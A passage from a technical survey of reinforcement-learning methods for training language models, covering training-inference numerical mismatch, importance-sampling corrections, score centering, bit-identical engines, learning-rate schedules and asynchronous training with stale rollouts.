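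None of these comparisons measured whether the models' written reasoning became more or less faithful to how they reached their answers. MiniMax's finding suggests a reason to check, because clipping removes from later updates the words that signal a model has noticed a possible mistake, and readers of its reasoning rely on those words. A separate experiment would be needed to tell whether a model trained with stricter clipping reconsiders less often or only writes these words less often.

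### Dropping the KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy can move on one batch, but the limit starts afresh with every new batch, so small permitted steps can add up to a large change over a whole run. The KL penalty limits this drift by keeping the policy near the reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. It requires a second model in memory and an extra pass over every rollout to compute the reference probabilities. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter reference take up 64 gigabytes. *DAPO* and MiniMax-M1 leave the penalty out, as do Bai and colleagues in all the methods they compare. Proximal KL does not replace it, because its snapshot moves along with the policy. Omitting the penalty is reasonable for mathematics with a reliable checker, since the training is meant to change how the model works and the penalty resists that change. But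 the penalty also helps preserve what the developer taught the model earlier, including manners, caution and readable prose. A mathematics checker rewards none of these, so without the penalty nothing in the objective favours keeping them. How much of them a model loses has to be measured separately from its accuracy on mathematics problems.

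## Generating with one engine and training with another

Before the first update on a batch, every importance ratio should equal 1, because the policy being trained is the same one that generated the rollouts. In most RL systems, the ratios differ slightly from 1 because two programs compute the probabilities. An *inference engine* such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts, and a *training engine* such as FSDP or Megatron computes the updates. Developers use both because software tuned for one job is slow at the other.

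When two engines load identical weights and give the same token different probabilities, the result is a *training-inference mismatch*. For token $o_t$ the gap is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{train}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{infer}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

A gap of 0.01 means that the training engine's probability is about 1% higher.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format. Adding 0.5 to 0.5 and then adding 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds down. Adding the other 0.5 then gives 2 again. Language models mostly use BF16, a 16-bit format with much smaller errors of the same kind.

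Each number in a layer's output is a sum of many products. The engine divides the sum among GPU cores, and often among several GPUs, and then adds up the partial sums. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) identifies this division of work as the main source of mismatch. The fastest division depends on the workload, so a rollout's probabilities can change with the number of other rollouts in its batch.

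The engines also use different *kernels*, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU. One kernel may perform two operations together and keep the intermediate value in 32 bits, while two separate kernels would round it to 16 bits between operations. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) tested the effect of this difference by switching compilation, which merges kernels, on or off in each engine while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training was stable when both engines used compilation and when neither did. When only one engine used it, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

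Quantization widens the gap. It stores weights or intermediate results in 8 or even 4 bits, which speeds up generation because the GPU has less to read from memory for each token. Developers often quantize only the inference engine and leave the training engine at 16 bits.

Mixture-of-experts models have an additional problem because their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router picks, sending the token through different weights. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the raw token scores from the two engines. In a dense model, which has no experts, the differences were all near zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were small but a few were very large, and these became more extreme as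 the engines used different experts in more layers.

Large gaps also occur in dense models. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares the two engines on one sentence written by Qwen3-8B. They nearly agree on most of its tokens, but after "The problem states", the inference engine generated "that", while the training engine's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break.

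### How small gaps add up

Suppose the two engines' log-probabilities differ by 0.001 on each of 10,000 tokens. If all the differences have the same sign, they add up to 10, and the engines' probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. If the signs are random, most of the differences cancel. The sum is then typically about $0.001\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$, so the probabilities differ by about 10%.

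Real gaps fall between these two cases. The inference engine samples from its own probabilities, so it tends to produce tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training engine does. This makes $\delta_t$ negative on average. Zhu and colleagues measured this one-sided part at 7–10% of the average size of the gap during normal training of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In the example above, that would add up to between −0.7 and −1 over the response, so the training engine would assign the response only 37–50% of the probability that the inference engine does. When training began to collapse, the one-sided part had grown to 51% of the average size of the gap.

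Zhu and colleagues also compared the gap on single tokens with the change in log-probability from one weight update. Among tokens of equal entropy, the median gap was 65–96% of the median change.

### Truncated importance sampling

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) brought the problem to wide attention in a blog post that August. They compared vLLM and FSDP on Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, and found tokens to which one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. They first suspected vLLM, which did not report the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, and patched it to do so. They also proposed a correction to the loss, *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which weights each token by the ratio of the engines' probabilities, up to a cap $C$:

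$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{TIS}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{infer}}}\left[\sum_t\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})},\,C\right)A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{train}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

A common choice is $C=2$. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.02 and the training engine gives it 0.10, the exact weight would be 5, and TIS reduces it to 2. The cap keeps a few tokens with huge ratios from dominating an update, but it leaves the correction for those tokens incomplete.

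The correction improved training of the 32-billion-parameter model. A later workshop version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that the correction also kept training stable even with quantized rollouts. Within weeks, several open-source RL libraries, including VeRL and OpenRLHF, had adopted TIS.

Later tests of TIS gave conflicting results. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several importance-sampling corrections on Qwen3-4B-Base, and only token-level TIS prevented a collapse. When Zhu and colleagues trained the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, it collapsed within 300 steps with or without TIS.

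### Training without the mismatch

A collapse that coincides with a growing mismatch could still have another cause, such as a high learning rate or a flawed reward. To separate these causes, the zero-mismatch study introduced VeXact, an inference engine that produces log-probabilities bit-for-bit identical to FSDP's. Both engines use the same model code and kernels. The kernels are *batch-invariant*, meaning that they always split each sum into parts and add them in the same way, whatever the batch size.

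The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and no rollout was out of date. Both runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on *DAPO*'s math problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and differed only in the inference engine.

| Inference engine | Training reward | Validation reward (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
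| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter dense model was also far more stable with VeXact. Zhu and colleagues later got the same result with a different bit-identical system. With ordinary engines, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked near step 220 and then fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, while with matched engines the model kept improving for all 300 steps. This is strong evidence that the mismatch is a cause of collapse in these set-ups, though many runs with two engines don't fail.

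The next experiments in the VeXact study used GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch. To compute the importance ratio, GRPO divides by the old policy's probability of each token, which either engine can supply. The training engine can calculate it again from the old weights, which is called *recomputation*, or the inference engine can pass along the probability it used to sample the token, which is called *bypass*.

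With VeXact the two are equal, and the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. VeXact was also more stable with other random seeds, with *DAPO*'s problems and with a small Llama model.

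### Why neither denominator works

Suppose the inference engine samples a token with probability 0.020 and the training engine gives it 0.025. If the training engine recomputes the probability in the ratio's denominator, the ratio starts at 0.025/0.025 = 1. The loss is then computed as if the training engine had sampled the token, and nothing corrects for the inference engine sampling it too rarely.

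With bypass, the ratio starts at 0.025/0.020 = 1.25. If the advantage is positive, this already exceeds the usual clipping limit of 1.2, so clipping removes the token before the model has learned anything from it. Jiang's *IsoExec* cites an extreme case that the company Fireworks reported from training GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20, whereas a run with bit-identical engines clipped no tokens and remained stable.

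The VeXact study offers another explanation for the failure of bypass. The optimizer computes its gradient through the training engine, so its updates are chosen to raise or lower probabilities as that engine calculates them. Some of these updates may have little effect, or the opposite effect, when the inference engine loads the new weights. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for ten steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then recalculated the token probabilities. For 17.3% of tokens, the probability had moved against the sign of the advantage, compared with none when they used VeXact.

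The contrast supports the explanation, but the zero is surprising. All tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token can easily push another the wrong way even with perfect arithmetic. Ten steps on one small model are too few to show how common such reversals are in longer runs. Repeating the measurement on a larger model would help show whether 17.3% is typical.

The usual warning signal missed the early decline. Training programs often estimate how far the policy has moved by averaging one of two quantities over tokens:

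$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=(\rho-1)-\log\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the importance ratio. Both average to a KL divergence when the tokens come from the policy in the denominator. With recomputation, the numerator and the denominator both come from the training engine, so the inference engine's probabilities never enter the estimate. Both measures stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward fell by half. With bypass they did rise.

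To find the damage, the researchers averaged each token's contribution to the loss, $-(\rho-1)A$, separately for positive and negative advantages. With recomputation, both averages shifted away from zero, more strongly for tokens with negative advantages. Averaging over all tokens regardless of advantage can't show this. Under recomputation, a direct measure of the difference between the two engines is a better monitor than $K_1$ or $K_3$. Ke and colleagues tracked such a measure, and it rose as their models collapsed, although only modestly in Qwen3-1.7B.

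### Drift and score centering

Supervised fine-tuning works well on text from an entirely different model, so it is odd that RL can fail because of rounding. Marek and Ryabinin explain this by splitting the expected update at one position in a text into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{infer}}}[A\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{infer}}}[A]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{infer}}}(A,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

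Here $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the weight change that makes the sampled token more probable, and $\bar s$ is its average over the tokens that the inference engine samples. The covariance measures which tokens go with higher rewards. When the engines agree, $\bar s$ is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias REINFORCE. When they disagree, the drift term pushes the training engine's probabilities towards the inference engine's if the average advantage at that position is positive, and away if it is negative.

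Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gets a reward of 1 for either, so there is nothing to learn. The training engine gives each token a probability of 50%, but the inference engine gives the first one 60%. The first token is sampled and reinforced more often, so the training engine's probability for it rises towards 60%. In supervised learning it would stop there. In RL, the inference engine then loads the new weights and applies the same distortion again. If the distortion multiplies the odds by 1.5 as before, the inference engine now gives the first token 69%, and the training engine's probability keeps rising.

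Subtracting the group average in GRPO doesn't remove drift. The advantages sum to zero over a group, but the expected advantage at a single position is usually positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake. Drift also affects tokens that make no difference to the reward, so it could change a model's tone or caution during mathematics training, though these experiments did not test this.

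*Score centering* replaces $s$ with $s-\bar s$, which cancels the drift. Computing the average $\bar s$ requires the inference engine's probabilities for its entire vocabulary at each position, and storing them for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Keeping only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimating the rest from the training engine worked as well as using the full vocabulary in every setting tested, and added less than 1% to training time.

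Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with increasingly coarse quantization of the inference engine, including its cache of results for earlier tokens. The table gives training accuracy.

| Inference engine | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | about the same | about the same |
| with the cache reduced to 4-bit floating point | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
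| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the VeXact experiment. Its uncorrected run with 8-bit generation stayed stable for 800 steps, while a closely related model in the VeXact experiment, with 16-bit generation, began to fail at step 280. Response length may explain the difference. Marek and Ryabinin used short responses and deliberately made the mismatch severe, whereas the VeXact run allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, over which the gaps could add up. Marek and Ryabinin themselves think a mild mismatch also causes damage, but over more steps.

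*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports similar results on Qwen3-0.6B with an 8-bit inference engine. After 40 steps of training on an arithmetic game, the model solved 26.4% of test problems without correction, 43.2% with TIS and 46.5% with score centering, which matched the result without quantization. The numerical gap stayed near 0.02 per token throughout. By contrast, the gap caused by outdated weights grows with each update, and score centering alone handles it poorly. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a KL penalty for that case.

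### Rejecting responses, replaying experts and changing precision

TIS corrects each token separately, as GRPO's own ratios do, so it leaves some bias. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response removes this bias, but Li and Liu (2025) show that the variance can grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\chi^2$ measures the largest disagreement at a single token. With $\chi^2=0.001$ and 10,000 tokens, this factor is about 22,000. To limit the variance, sequence-level methods cap the product or discard responses on which the engines disagree too much.

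Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) turned to such methods after four GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B-Base failed while the model was learning to use tools. Standard fixes didn't help, and even the on-policy runs collapsed. DeepSeek later adopted a version of their rule for its V3.2 model. This version uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios to decide whether to reject it, so that long responses aren't rejected simply for being long.

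In the VeXact study, a combination of TIS and sequence rejection came closest to the mismatch-free run. Rejection worked better with the ratio between the two engines than with the ratio between the current policy and the inference engine, because the second ratio also includes changes from ordinary learning. The study did not test TIS without rejection, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed. Rejection also wastes the GPU time spent generating the rejected responses, some of which may have been useful, and the reward curve does not show this waste.

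Yu and colleagues compared these corrections on three mixture-of-experts models, with three runs per setting. They trained all the models on GSM8K, and the table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop: drop tokens whose ratio leaves a set interval | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
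| Sequence-level masking | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Calibrated importance sampling, the paper's own method, sets a higher cap for less likely tokens. For a token with probability $p$ under the training engine, the cap is $1+2.3(1-p)$, or about 3.1 at $p=0.1$ and 1.2 at $p=0.9$. A given difference in raw scores changes the ratio a lot for an unlikely token and very little for a likely one, so a fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens. The gains on the two stronger models are small. Accuracy can be very sensitive to the cap, and a badly tuned correction can be worse than none. Lowering TIS's fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 on the smallest model cut average accuracy from 31.4% to 8.9%, far below the untrained model's 28.9%.

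FP16, another 16-bit format, covers a narrower range of numbers than BF16 but has three more bits of precision, which makes rounding errors about eight times smaller. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that switching both engines to FP16 reduced the mismatch and stabilized training. Later, Yu and colleagues found it barely better than no correction, and an FP16 run by Zhang and colleagues collapsed much like their BF16 run. FP16 is still easy to try because it doesn't change the loss or how the engines divide their work, but it doesn't guarantee that the two engines' routers will select the same experts.

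*Routing replay* records which experts processed each token and uses the same ones during training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a version called Rollout Routing Replay, in which the training engine reuses the inference engine's choices. This substantially reduced the KL divergence between the engines. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguishes it from an older version that replays the training engine's own earlier choices. The older version keeps the experts fixed while the weights change, but the inference engine may have used different ones. Routing replay requires the system to store and transfer the choices for every token and layer, and it does not remove ordinary rounding differences.

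Developers often combine several of these remedies. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run that used a single engine and one set of weights for both generation and training. The run still replayed expert choices and calculated the final token scores in 32 bits, because different kernels were evaluating the same model. Combining remedies can slow training. Zhu and colleagues found that corrections of this kind increased step time by up to 47%.

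### Making the arithmetic identical

Making the two engines produce bit-identical results removes the mismatch between them, but the resulting slowdown varies widely. Most systems that do this force both engines to add numbers in one fixed order, which rules out many of the methods that make each engine fast. Zhu and colleagues report that this reduces training throughput by up to 91%. They were promoting a faster alternative, so their comparison may favour cases where the slowdown is large.

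IsoExec adds much less overhead than that. It gives vLLM and Megatron a shared specification for every choice that affects rounding, and checks at run time that both follow it. Jiang trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with it on eight GPUs. The average step took 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225, or 25% longer. After 50 steps, IsoExec had produced no meaningful gain in reward. In the VeXact study and in the run by Zhu and colleagues, models of similar size began to decline only after more than 200 steps, so 50 steps may have been too few to show a benefit. IsoExec also helps with debugging, because engineers can rule out the engines as the cause when a run fails.

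Zhu and colleagues built UniMatch, which lets each engine keep its own way of dividing the work. Where possible, each GPU computes complete outputs, so the engine only has to collect them. Where partial sums are unavoidable, UniMatch converts them to integers, which give the same total whichever order they are added in. Step times were 0.98 to 1.04 times those of the ordinary engines. If other groups reproduce this on more models and hardware, there will be little reason to accept the mismatch to save time.

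The two engines may not need to agree completely. Ke and colleagues prevented collapse in four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by changing only where the training engine rounds its intermediate values in three parts of the model. Changing just one of these parts, the rotary position embedding that encodes each token's position, was enough. This added 0.9–2.0% to the training computation.

With this change, the Qwen3-1.7B run no longer collapsed, even though the estimated KL divergence between the engines fell by only 3.4%. The size of the average mismatch is evidently a poor predictor of collapse. Ke and colleagues also found that the values rounded in these places are unevenly distributed between the numbers BF16 can represent. Errors there may be less likely to cancel, which would fit the idea that a small persistent bias does more harm than larger random noise.

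### The learning-rate explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that the instability is more an optimization problem than an arithmetic one. Their Qwen3-4B-Base run collapsed around step 300 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Cutting the rate to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch, although the engines and their rounding were unchanged. They suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have bigger effects, and that the mismatch and gradient noise then grow together.

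Cutting the learning rate from the start would slow early learning, so they wait for a warning sign, a surge in response length. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000 around step 100. They derive an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the response length, so a response three times as long could have up to nine times the error. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge. With intervals of 204 steps for the 4-billion-parameter model and 160 for the 8-billion-parameter model, training stayed stable and peak accuracy improved. An interval of 250 steps on the smaller model only delayed the collapse. The schedule also kept the FP16 run from collapsing.

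This result is compatible with the VeXact experiment. If each update amplifies the error in the next, either removing the error or making the updates smaller can prevent collapse. The constant gap that Li and colleagues measured is also consistent with this explanation, because their runs lasted only 40 steps and ended before any collapse.

However, lowering the learning rate does not correct the direction of the update. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a lower rate reduces the penalty from noise faster than it reduces useful progress, but the main effect of bias shrinks only in proportion to progress. Training can therefore look stable while the model learns something different from what it would have learned through exact on-policy training. Accuracy curves alone would not reveal this difference. Detecting it would require comparing the finished model with one trained using matched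 engines, on tasks that the reward did not cover.

### Quantization noise and exploration

Quantization noise may help a model explore during training. *QeRL* (2025) reports that quantized models sampled with higher entropy and that their rewards rose faster than those of 16-bit models. The proposed explanation is that small distortions of the weights lead the model to try tokens it would otherwise rarely choose. This could counteract the loss of variety that clipping and successful training tend to cause. However, the noise is fixed, so it can't adapt to the stage of training.

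*QaRL* (2026) found that long responses from quantized engines tended to break down into repetitive, meaningless tokens, and that combining low-precision generation with full-precision updates made training unstable. Its remedy is to run the training engine's forward calculation at the same low precision as generation and to limit the updates from failed responses. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method scored 5.5 points higher than ordinary training with quantized rollouts and kept the speed advantage of low-precision generation.

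## Training on rollouts from older versions of the model

In *asynchronous* training, generation and updates run in parallel, so the policy is trained on text that earlier versions of it generated. Two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, and in asynchronous training the weights differ too. Running in parallel can make training much faster. On a research task with long responses and many document searches, *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 546 seconds per training step when generation and updates took turns and 219 seconds when they ran at the same time.

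### Several versions in one rollout

The trainer can update the weights several times before a long rollout finishes. For example, if the inference engine starts a 20,000-token response with version 10 of the policy, the trainer may have produced several newer versions by the time the response is complete.

1. Version 10 writes the first 6,000 tokens. Meanwhile the trainer finishes an update, which produces version 11.
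2. The engine interrupts the rollout and loads version 11. It throws away its cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far, because the old weights produced them. It then processes the prompt and the 6,000 tokens again with the new weights and continues from token 6,001.
3. At token 15,000, version 12 arrives and the engine repeats the procedure. Version 12 writes the last 5,000 tokens.
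4. A checker scores the finished rollout, which waits in a buffer while the trainer produces version 13.
5. The trainer uses the rollout to update version 13. The first 6,000 tokens are now three versions old, the next 9,000 are two versions old and the last 5,000 are one version old.

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) works this way. It interrupts rollouts to load new weights instead of waiting for the longest one to finish, which raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The rollouts that Zhou and colleagues pause and resume in *APRIL* also combine text from different versions of the model, with no more than five versions in any rollout.

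When several versions write one rollout, each new version has to continue reasoning that it might not have produced itself. Hu and colleagues object that this departs from the standard formulation of RL and may lower the quality of the rollouts. Their system, DORA, keeps several versions running side by side. Version 10 would write all 20,000 tokens on its own GPUs while newer versions started new rollouts on others. The engine never has to reprocess the text, because the weights don't change during the rollout. But if the rollout reached the trainer at version 13, every token would be three versions old, compared with an average of about two when several versions write the rollout.

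### Staleness limits

Without a limit, generation could run far ahead of training. *AReaL* starts a new rollout only if

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts started so far, including the new one, $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the current version and $\eta$ is the maximum staleness. The brackets mean rounding down. With batches of 512, version 10 and $\eta=4$, the system can start rollouts up to number 7,680. The trainer has already used 5,120, so at most 2,560 rollouts, or five batches, are in progress or waiting. With $\eta=0$ there is only ever one batch, and training is synchronous.

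This rule restricts how many rollouts the system starts, but a slow rollout can still miss its intended batch. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Part II* that the rule controls the average freshness of a batch. Their system, ROLL Flash, instead limits how many versions old each rollout can be, counting from the version that started it. DORA allows a fixed number of active versions and retires the oldest only when all its rollouts have reached the trainer.

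Staleness figures from different papers are hard to compare. Fu and colleagues count staleness in training steps, each with four weight updates, so their limit of 8 allows a lag of about 32 updates. Most rollouts may be much fresher than the limit allows. How far the policy moves in a given number of updates also depends on the learning rate and the loss.

### A separate anchor for clipping

In GRPO, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is used both to correct for the policy that generated the data and to set the centre of the clipping range. These uses conflict when the data are old. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.02 when an old version generated it, and the current policy gives it 0.03 after learning from other batches. Its ratio starts at 1.5, above the usual limit of 1.2. Clipping therefore excludes the token from even the first update if its advantage is positive, but if its advantage is negative,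 the update still lowers its probability. As a result, old data tend to pull the policy back towards the version that generated them.

Fu and colleagues use an objective that separates the two functions:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{gen}}}\left[\sum_t\frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}\min\big(u_tA_t,\;\text{clip}(u_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)\right],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}}$$

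Here $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model version that generated the token, and $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is the policy at the start of the current training step. In the example, the first fraction is 1.5 and $u_t$ starts at 1, so the token contributes to the update, and its probability can rise to 0.036 before clipping takes effect. This method requires an extra pass over each batch to compute the anchor's probabilities.

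Fu and colleagues tested this objective by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics for 250 steps at each staleness limit. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, where the model scored 29.3% before training.

| Maximum staleness | Standard objective | Separate anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0% | same run |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
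| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| no limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

The separate anchor did better at every limit. The standard run with a limit of 4 ended below its starting score and far below the runs with limits of 8 and 16. Staleness is unlikely to explain this. Each setting had only one run, all with the same random seed, and the failed run would probably have succeeded with a different seed. With only one run per setting, the table also can't show exactly where the separate anchor stops being enough.

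### Speed gained and accuracy lost

| System | Speed compared with synchronous training | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast | −0.2 to +1.4 points on the main test |
| APRIL | generation throughput 22.5% higher on average | −1.6 to +12.8 points |
| ROLL Flash | up to 2.24 times as fast on mathematics, 2.72 on agent tasks | small, in both directions |
| DORA | up to 2.12 times as fast | about the same convergence |

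These speedups depend on the baseline. AReaL's highest figure is 2.77 times the speed of its own synchronous mode, but the same run was only 2.27 times as fast as VeRL, a widely used synchronous system. Hu and colleagues also used DORA on thousands of processors to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a 560-billion-parameter model, and generation ran up to 6.2 times as fast.

APRIL raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points across twelve comparisons, but most of that gain came from two of them, both with the 4-billion-parameter model on the same dataset. Those two supplied 21 of the 24.8 points gained, and the other ten averaged a gain of 0.4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that slightly stale rollouts add useful variety, but the two large gains could instead come from failures in the baseline runs. In several runs without APRIL, responses suddenly grew longer late in training until all of them hit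 the length limit, and scores fell. None of APRIL's own runs failed that way, which counts in its favour, but avoiding such failures wouldn't show that stale data teach a model more.

Allowing a small lag provides most of the speedup. In AReaL runs on eight GPUs, raising the lag limit from 0 to 1 increased throughput by 76%, and raising it from 1 to 16 added another 9%. Lu and colleagues, with 24 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, gained 28% at a limit of 1 and 64% at 2, with no further gain at higher limits. Longer responses and smaller batches need a larger limit, but in their tests 4 was always enough. A developer who allows a lag of 16 or 32 may be taking on the risks of very old data for almost no extra speed.

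### Why old data can make training unstable

Asynchronous training can also collapse in settings where synchronous training is stable. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with standard GRPO and a fixed lag. Training remained stable with fresh rollouts, but it collapsed around step 220 with a lag of 8 updates, step 150 with a lag of 16, and step 130 with a lag of 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

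Before each collapse, successive gradients began to point in similar directions. Xu and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In synchronous training it stayed close to 0. At a lag of 8, its magnitude jumped around step 180, about 40 steps before the reward fell. At a lag of 16, it began rising around step 80, about 70 steps before the reward fell.

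Old rollouts don't reflect the latest updates, so the trainer can keep repeating a correction it has already made. This can move the weights much farther, because steps in the same direction add up. Sixteen steps of equal length take the weights sixteen step-lengths from where they started if they all point the same way, but only four if they are at right angles to each other.

Gradient Alignment Control (GAC) compares each gradient with the previous one. If the two are moderately similar, it shrinks the part of the new gradient that lies along the old one, and if they are very similar, it skips the update. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, and the last two columns use a lag of 16.

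| Model | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO with old data | GAC with old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

GAC recovered nearly all the lost accuracy even though its data were just as old, which is good evidence that the repeated direction causes much of the damage. However, GAC also shrinks some updates and skips others, and Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate experiments showed that smaller steps alone can prevent collapse.

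Lu and colleagues saw no such failure with ordinary GRPO when they capped the lag at 2 or 8. Xu and colleagues kept the lag at 8 throughout, rather than letting it vary up to 8, so the two results may not conflict. The standard GRPO runs in *GAC* also clipped around the policy that generated the data, so their collapse isn't evidence against using a separate anchor.

### Objectives that tolerate old data

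Xu and colleagues changed the gradient and kept the objective. Others argue that a suitable objective needs no fresh data at all. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, start from the goal of raising the reward while staying close to the current policy $\pi_t$. For the policy $\pi$ that does this best, any two responses to the same prompt satisfy

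$$R_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(o_1\mid q)}{\pi_t(o_1\mid q)}=R_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(o_2\mid q)}{\pi_t(o_2\mid q)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the cost of moving away from $\pi_t$. Squaring the difference between the two sides and adding up over all pairs in a group gives a loss. One gradient step on that loss, starting from $\pi_t$, turns out to be REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline. The equation holds for any two responses, whichever policy wrote them, so the derivation never assumes on-policy data.

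A small example from the same paper shows that this does not guarantee a good result. A model chooses among three actions with rewards 0, 0.8 and 1, and learns from an old policy that chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward in the data is 0.58. Each action's frequency multiplied by its advantage gives the strength of its update, which is −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042 respectively, so the second action gains fastest. With old data, the average stays at 0.58 and the model settles on the second action, although the third is better. With fresh data, the average would rise towards 0.8 as the model came to prefer the second action. That action's advantage would then shrink towards zero, and the model would shift to the third. A staleness limit prevents the extreme case, because the data must eventually come from newer versions of the model.

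Their experiments suggest that limiting the update matters more than correcting for the older policy. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO-style training performed almost identically with and without importance ratios as weights, as long as clipping remained. Plain REINFORCE, which uses neither, collapsed. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without making it less stable, except when all the data came from the initial model. This is consistent with the argument for a separate anchor, since a wide range also keeps tokens whose probabilities have changed since an older version of the model generated them.

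OAPL, from Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, uses neither importance weights nor clipping. It minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(o_i\mid q)}-(R_i-\hat V)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{R_i/\beta}$$

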